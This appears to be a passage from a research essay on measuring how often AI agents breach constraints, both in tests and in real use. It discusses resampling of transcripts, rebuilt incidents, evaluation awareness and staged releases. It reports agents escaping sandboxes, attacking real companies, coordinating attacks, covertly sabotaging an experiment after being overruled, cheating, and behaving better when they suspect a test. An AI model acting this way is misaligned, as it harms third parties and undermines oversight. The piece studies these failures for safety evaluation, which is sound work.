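AISI's 21 percent for Mythos 5 falls between the two. Every run had open internet access and a hard task, but only some had a prompt that made the task look impossible, and no auditor steered the agent towards misconduct. The definitions of a bad action also differ, so the gap between 21 and 82 percent can't be attributed to any one of these conditions.

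Properly sealed test environments reduce P(S), and Anthropic believes they would have prevented all four incidents. Training reduces P(B given S). If a company gives its agents ten times as many impossible tasks with open internet access, its marginal rate will rise about tenfold even with the same model, and a low rate in the archive does not predict that increase.

Mythos 5's 82 percent rate depends on the situation tested. Anthropic cautions that the auditor actively tries to elicit bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. In a second set of simulations, where ordinary coding tasks could not be finished without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 almost never. In a third set, modelled on the OpenAI incident, none of the eight production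 models carried out the attack.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are a large improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but not on some older models. In the hacking exercise, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 21 to 27 percent, slightly below the two newer models. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than part of a downward trend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' behaviour.

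In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake, which they were in this test. Excluding those runs would cut the headline rate from 82 percent to zero. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their simulated replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

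### Resampling from a point in a transcript

Rebuilding a whole incident changes many details at once. Resampling keeps the original record. The researcher cuts a transcript just before an action of interest, gives the model everything up to that point, and lets it continue many times with different seeds. The share of continuations that contain the action estimates

r(h) = P(action given history h),

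where h is the transcript up to the cut. The researcher can then change one thing in the history, for example by adding a warning, and measure how much r changes. Multilevel splitting also restarts saved states, but it multiplies the result by the chance of reaching them. Resampling alone leaves out that chance, so it measures how settled the agent's course was at that moment and cannot give a leak rate.

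Resampling overturned one of Anthropic's first conclusions. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later resampled from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of continuations, so the original stop had been lucky. Over ten such stretches, the chance of stopping at least once would be 43 percent if they were independent, but 5.5 percent if they all went the same way. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

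Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where the agent was about to commit to the harmful plan. In about 45 percent of continuations, the agent acted outside the sandbox. Evidence that the systems were real made it far more likely to acknowledge that they might be (88 percent, up from about 11) but hardly changed what it did. A single line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22 percent of continuations the agent then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

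Stating a limit also worked, but the effect weakened within a few turns. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. A leak rate measured with a rule at the top of the prompt may therefore be too low for long runs, where the agent can break the rule hours after reading it.

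Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It acted against the real company in 69 percent of continuations from the unedited transcript. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67 percent), since the model had already accepted that. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and almost all of those cases involved only reading. A firm instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. This is the best evidence that the missing scope statement mattered, at least for this model. The published percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per condition. That would give the 69 percent a margin of error of about 13 points, so the drop is much too large to be noise.

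Resampling has its own biases. The history contains the agent's earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Another model has to simulate the results of any new actions, and language models did most of the grading. Sampling more continuations from the same point also can't make up for having only one transcript, just as running more seeds can't make up for having too few scenarios.

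Replaying one model's transcript with another model is even less reliable. At the decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 always declined to proceed, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. At the corresponding point in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. But it might never have started that course of action itself, and Anthropic sampled only one turn.

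### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

Most companies do not publish transcripts, so outsiders have to work from news stories and short statements. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, automated this with a system called ROGUE-AI. From 253 reports, AI agents built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication has a matched control that removes only the cause the report blames. In one, a coding agent wipes a company's live database because its tests use the same database. In the control, the tests use a temporary one. Code inspects the final state to decide whether harm occurred, and the effect of the blamed cause is

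τ = P(harm with the cause) − P(harm without it).

Five current models each ran three times in every condition. They caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1 percent of control sessions, which left it out. The controls make this stronger evidence about causes than Anthropic's or AISI's reproductions, which had none.

However, these rates measure harm, and most of the incidents involved no stated rule. In the eight replications where the original agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction, the two GPT models caused no harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 23 percent of sessions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 percent. With about 24 sessions per model, the GPT models' results are still compatible with a true rate of about 12 percent.

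Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of 108 replications. A replication counts as reproduced if any model causes harm in any session, so adding runs or models can raise the share but not lower it. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 replications, or 53 percent. Older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 more. Another 16 reproduced it after the researchers adjusted them, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

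Three sessions per model are too few to estimate how often a model causes harm in a replication. In a replication involving a wiki, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in one of three sessions, and in 12 of 30 when the researchers repeated it. In another, based on an agent that overpaid from a cryptocurrency wallet, the same model did not overpay in any of 60 repeated sessions. Wang and colleagues reproduced a $441,000 wallet transfer only with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, and conclude that current models no longer make that mistake. But 60 sessions without an overpayment are compatible with a rate of up to 4.9 percent, so they cannot establish this for a payments agent that handles thousands of transfers.

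Differences between replications accounted for 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models accounted for only 2 percent. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, however, rates ranged from 12 to 82 percent depending on the model. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested only one type of situation and chose one in which Mythos 5 had already behaved unusually badly.

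Wang and colleagues also resampled 208 harmful sessions. They cut each one at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with and without various edits. Only 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated. In 118, at least one edit removed the harm, most often by deleting the task's request for the step or by pointing out the hazard. The count of 118 is probably too low, because their rule requires that the 95 percent intervals before and after the edit not overlap. With five repeats on each side, that happens only if harm falls from five out of five to zero.

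The OpenAI incident shows how hard it is to count violations when agents influence one another. According to METR's investigation, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, about 1,200 agents used a message board that one of them had set up without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In a replication of only the first step, 70 agents worked side by side, and half lacked a key they needed. When their configuration listed a message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help on it. When it listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A standard test puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about 3 in 10,000. However, the test treats every agent as independent, and all 35 had read other agents' posts. It would be sounder to compare groups of agents, but there were only a few groups.

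To check the replications, the researchers had a different model rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. The overall rates of harm were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions matched in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The average over many rebuilt incidents is therefore much more dependable than the result for any one of them.

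## Why rates in tests differ from rates in use

The formula that reconciled Anthropic's 4 in 100,000 with its 82 percent separated dangerous runs from all others. It extends to any number of situations, so an agent's breach rate in use is

R = Σ wₛ × pₛ.

Here wₛ is the share of runs in which situation s arises, and pₛ is the breach rate in that situation. Tests measure pₛ but rarely measure wₛ.

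Suppose an agent sometimes lacks a password and can see one that belongs to somebody else. If this situation arises in one run in 10,000, and the agent breaches a constraint in 30 percent of those runs, the situation contributes 0.3 × 0.0001, or 3 breaches per 100,000 runs. If the 30 percent comes from 100 test runs, its 95 percent interval is 22 to 40 percent, so the contribution is between 2.2 and 4.0 per 100,000. But if nobody has counted how often the situation arises, and the engineers' guesses run from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the contribution could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30 per 100,000. More test runs would make the 30 percent more precise but wouldn't narrow that hundredfold range.

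Breaches in the 9,999 ordinary runs also count. A breach rate of 1 in 100,000 in those runs would raise the total by a third, and ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 ordinary runs without a breach.

### Scenarios that someone went looking for

Testers mostly write scenarios in which they expect breaches, because they learn little from an agent that has no temptation to breach a constraint. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such scenarios. They invented simulated workplaces, ran models in them with an automated auditor and read the transcripts for serious misconduct. In one scenario, the agent is a research assistant at an AI company whose managers have overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other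 ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

Lynch and colleagues call their frequencies rough estimates and advise caution, because they were looking for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. They developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A rate of zero for another model may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario in which it would fail.

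Searching for the scenario with the most breaches inflates the measured rate, and some of that inflation is luck that fresh runs remove. Suppose a tester tries 50 versions of a scenario ten times each, and every version has a true breach rate of 10 percent. The worst-looking version will almost certainly show 30 percent or more, but fresh runs of it would show about 10 percent. If the chosen version really is worse than the others, fresh runs will still show a higher rate, which is correct only for that version.

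The selection of test situations can also make test rates too low. Anthropic writes that before its 2026 incidents it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company's test rates therefore left out that situation and gave no warning of what Mythos 5 would do in it.

### The tested agent and the released one

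Test versions often lack the safeguards that customers get. AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. The models in Anthropic's incidents also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. Anthropic later applied auto mode, its check on commands, to three of the incidents and found that it would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of an internal research model's.

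Those are shares of actions, so they don't translate directly into a lower breach rate. In a few follow-up runs, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. A safeguard like this lowers the rate of completed breaches but can increase the number of attempts, so a tester can't use the same correction factor for every severity grade.

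The breach rate also depends on how long a run lasts. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If an agent has a constant 1 percent chance of a breach in each hour, 1 percent of one-hour tests will contain a breach, but 18 percent of 20-hour runs will. The hourly chance may not be constant, since the reminder about scope that Anthropic inserted into Mythos 5's transcript lost much of its effect within a few turns. Anthropic is now extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns and to groups of agents.

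A model can change between testing and release. Anthropic scores models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end, so a tester with an early copy would have measured a rather different model. Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5. It released the one that did slightly worse on alignment tests, because the difference was within normal variation and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain training environments out of that version.

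### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Language models usually play the users in these tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that messages that seem machine-written could reveal the simulation. The test environment can reveal even more. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can make leak rates in tests differ from those in use if the model then behaves differently.

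The simplest way to measure how often a model notices a test is to search its reasoning for remarks about tests. Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to 33 percent of Claude 3.7's runs in one version of a test. It called this a lower bound, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The count can also rise for reasons other than greater awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports about 30 percent more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and to how the model worded them.

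In the UK institute's case study, Souly and colleagues simulated an AI company in which the model works as a research assistant and has chances to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Although Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling them from real sessions when asked to.

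Counting remarks is complicated because the automated evaluator can rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model's output expresses suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore measured outcomes separately for the last branch of each conversation, for any branch, and as an average over branches.

They also separated suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. They summarised the tasks in logs of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the same tasks in their simulation. The best model could tell which of two transcripts came from a test 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every model that compared the sabotage scenarios with real sessions still rated the scenarios as more like tests. A better simulation can't fix that, because the task itself is unusual.

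Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion need not invalidate a test, since the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This holds if the tasks arise in the same proportions in real use, but many of the risks they test for occur only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught would have produced the same result.

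Developers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, nobody can correct a leak rate. If a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, then

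test rate = a × p(breach if it suspects) + (1 − a) × p(breach if it doesn't),

and knowing a alone doesn't reveal either of the other two terms.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

Newer Claude models misuse what they find outside Siren's sandboxes far less often than Mythos 5 did. *When an agent can escape*, by the blogger claudenews (2026), reports Anthropic's caution that the newer models may be more careful because they suspect a test. Siren's co-author Oscar O'Rahilly credits the added training. He also says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). If so, Claude misbehaves more when it suspects a test, which makes Siren's rates higher than they would be in real use.

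The best evidence that newer models owe some of their good results to recognizing that they are being tested is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the environment "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

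How much of the fall from 57 to 34 percent is real improvement depends on how often Fable 5.2 suspected a test in runs without the line. If it never did, the whole fall is real. If it suspected a test in 46 percent of those runs and cheated in only 7 percent of them, it must have cheated in about 57 percent of the others, and its suspicion would explain the whole fall. cheema cites a 43 percent rate of suspicion for Mythos 5.2, which comes from other tests but makes a rate this high plausible. peralice, who calls the work very tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a flaw in it.

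Earlier work also suggests that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when they deleted the model's remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted such remarks. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and thought this awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

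But in a study by OpenAI researchers, all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks worse in tests than in comparable real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and stating the true purpose moved results in the opposite direction from stating a false one. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

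The apparent purpose of a test may reconcile the findings. peralice's line told the model that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A test that appears to check honesty gives a model a reason to be careful, whereas one that appears to measure hacking skill gives it a reason to attack. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm only when its reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake. Awareness of a test can therefore raise or lower the measured leak rate, so a tester can't assume that the true rate is higher.

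Models that often suspect they are being tested can still misbehave. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned tests more often than any other model Apollo had evaluated, and still took covert actions. In the overruled-experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, which is no real difference.

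Some of the improvement seems genuine. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the setting was fake, and were less likely to do severe harm even when they did. Better recognition of tests doesn't easily explain that, unless the newer models had also become less likely to say when they recognised one. Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more practice at respecting boundaries. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks, but the rate would fall whether models had improved or had become better at recognising tests. Repeating peralice's comparison on Siren's scenarios, with several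 statements of the test's purpose, would be more informative.

### Counting situations in real logs

A tester can estimate w by searching logs of real use for the situation instead of the breach. This is easier than counting breaches, because a situation is more common than the breaches it leads to and the tester doesn't have to judge the agent's conduct. The tester then multiplies each scenario's breach rate by the observed frequency of its situation and adds up the results to get a reweighted estimate of R.

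The refund shop's figure of 1.1 percent for ordinary days was an estimate of this kind. The queue with one large request contributed nothing to it, because all 25 of its test runs were clean. But 25 clean runs are compatible with a breach rate of up to 11 percent, and that queue makes up 20 percent of ordinary work, so it could be adding as much as 2.3 percentage points, twice the whole estimate. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate of R is most precise when each situation gets runs in proportion to wₛ√(pₛ(1 − pₛ)). If the true rate for the queue with one large request were 5 percent, it should get about 59 percent of the runs that contain a large request, and the five-request queue, where the shop found most of its breaches, only about 12 percent.

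Reweighting has limits. A detector that wrongly flags one ordinary run in 1,000 would make a one-in-10,000 situation look 11 times as common as it is, so people have to check the flagged runs. The agent also has to be as likely to do something prohibited in the logged situation as in the test version. And a company about to give an agent a new kind of work has no logs of that work to count.

### Replays and staged releases

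Building scenarios from real sessions, as Souly and colleagues did, makes it harder for agents to recognise tests. Anthropic also made transcripts more realistic in version 2.0 of Petri, its auditing tool. But realistic tests can still differ from real use in how often a situation occurs. A random sample of 10,000 real sessions will contain a one-in-10,000 situation about once.

Resampling from real sessions, as Anthropic did with its incident transcripts, keeps more of the original detail. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic did this with Claude Code transcripts and found Mythos Preview less destructive than Opus 4.6. On a related test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

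Replay works best combined with counting. From a million logged sessions, a tester could pick out the 100 or so that contain the dangerous situation, replay each one 20 times, and multiply the breach rate by one in 10,000, the share of sessions that contain the situation. Because of the design effect, the 2,000 replays would give only as much information as far fewer independent runs. The old logs also give the wrong weights if the new model would have avoided the situation or got into others that the old model never met.

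In a staged release, a developer gives the agent to a small share of users and monitors it before expanding. The developer doesn't have to estimate w, because real users supply the situations. Suppose the agent handles 1 percent of a workload of a million runs a day, and the true rate is 3 breaches per 100,000 runs. The agent would then commit about one breach every three days, with a 95 percent chance of at least one within ten days. If the monitor catches only half the breaches, the developer would need 20 days for the same chance of detecting one.

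OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Anthropic says it does not rely only on audits before release, and has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. But breaches in a staged release affect real people, so staged release is better suited to measuring mistaken refunds than leaked medical records. The first users may also give the agent easier or stranger work than later users will, and the measured rate will be out of date once the mix of work changes.
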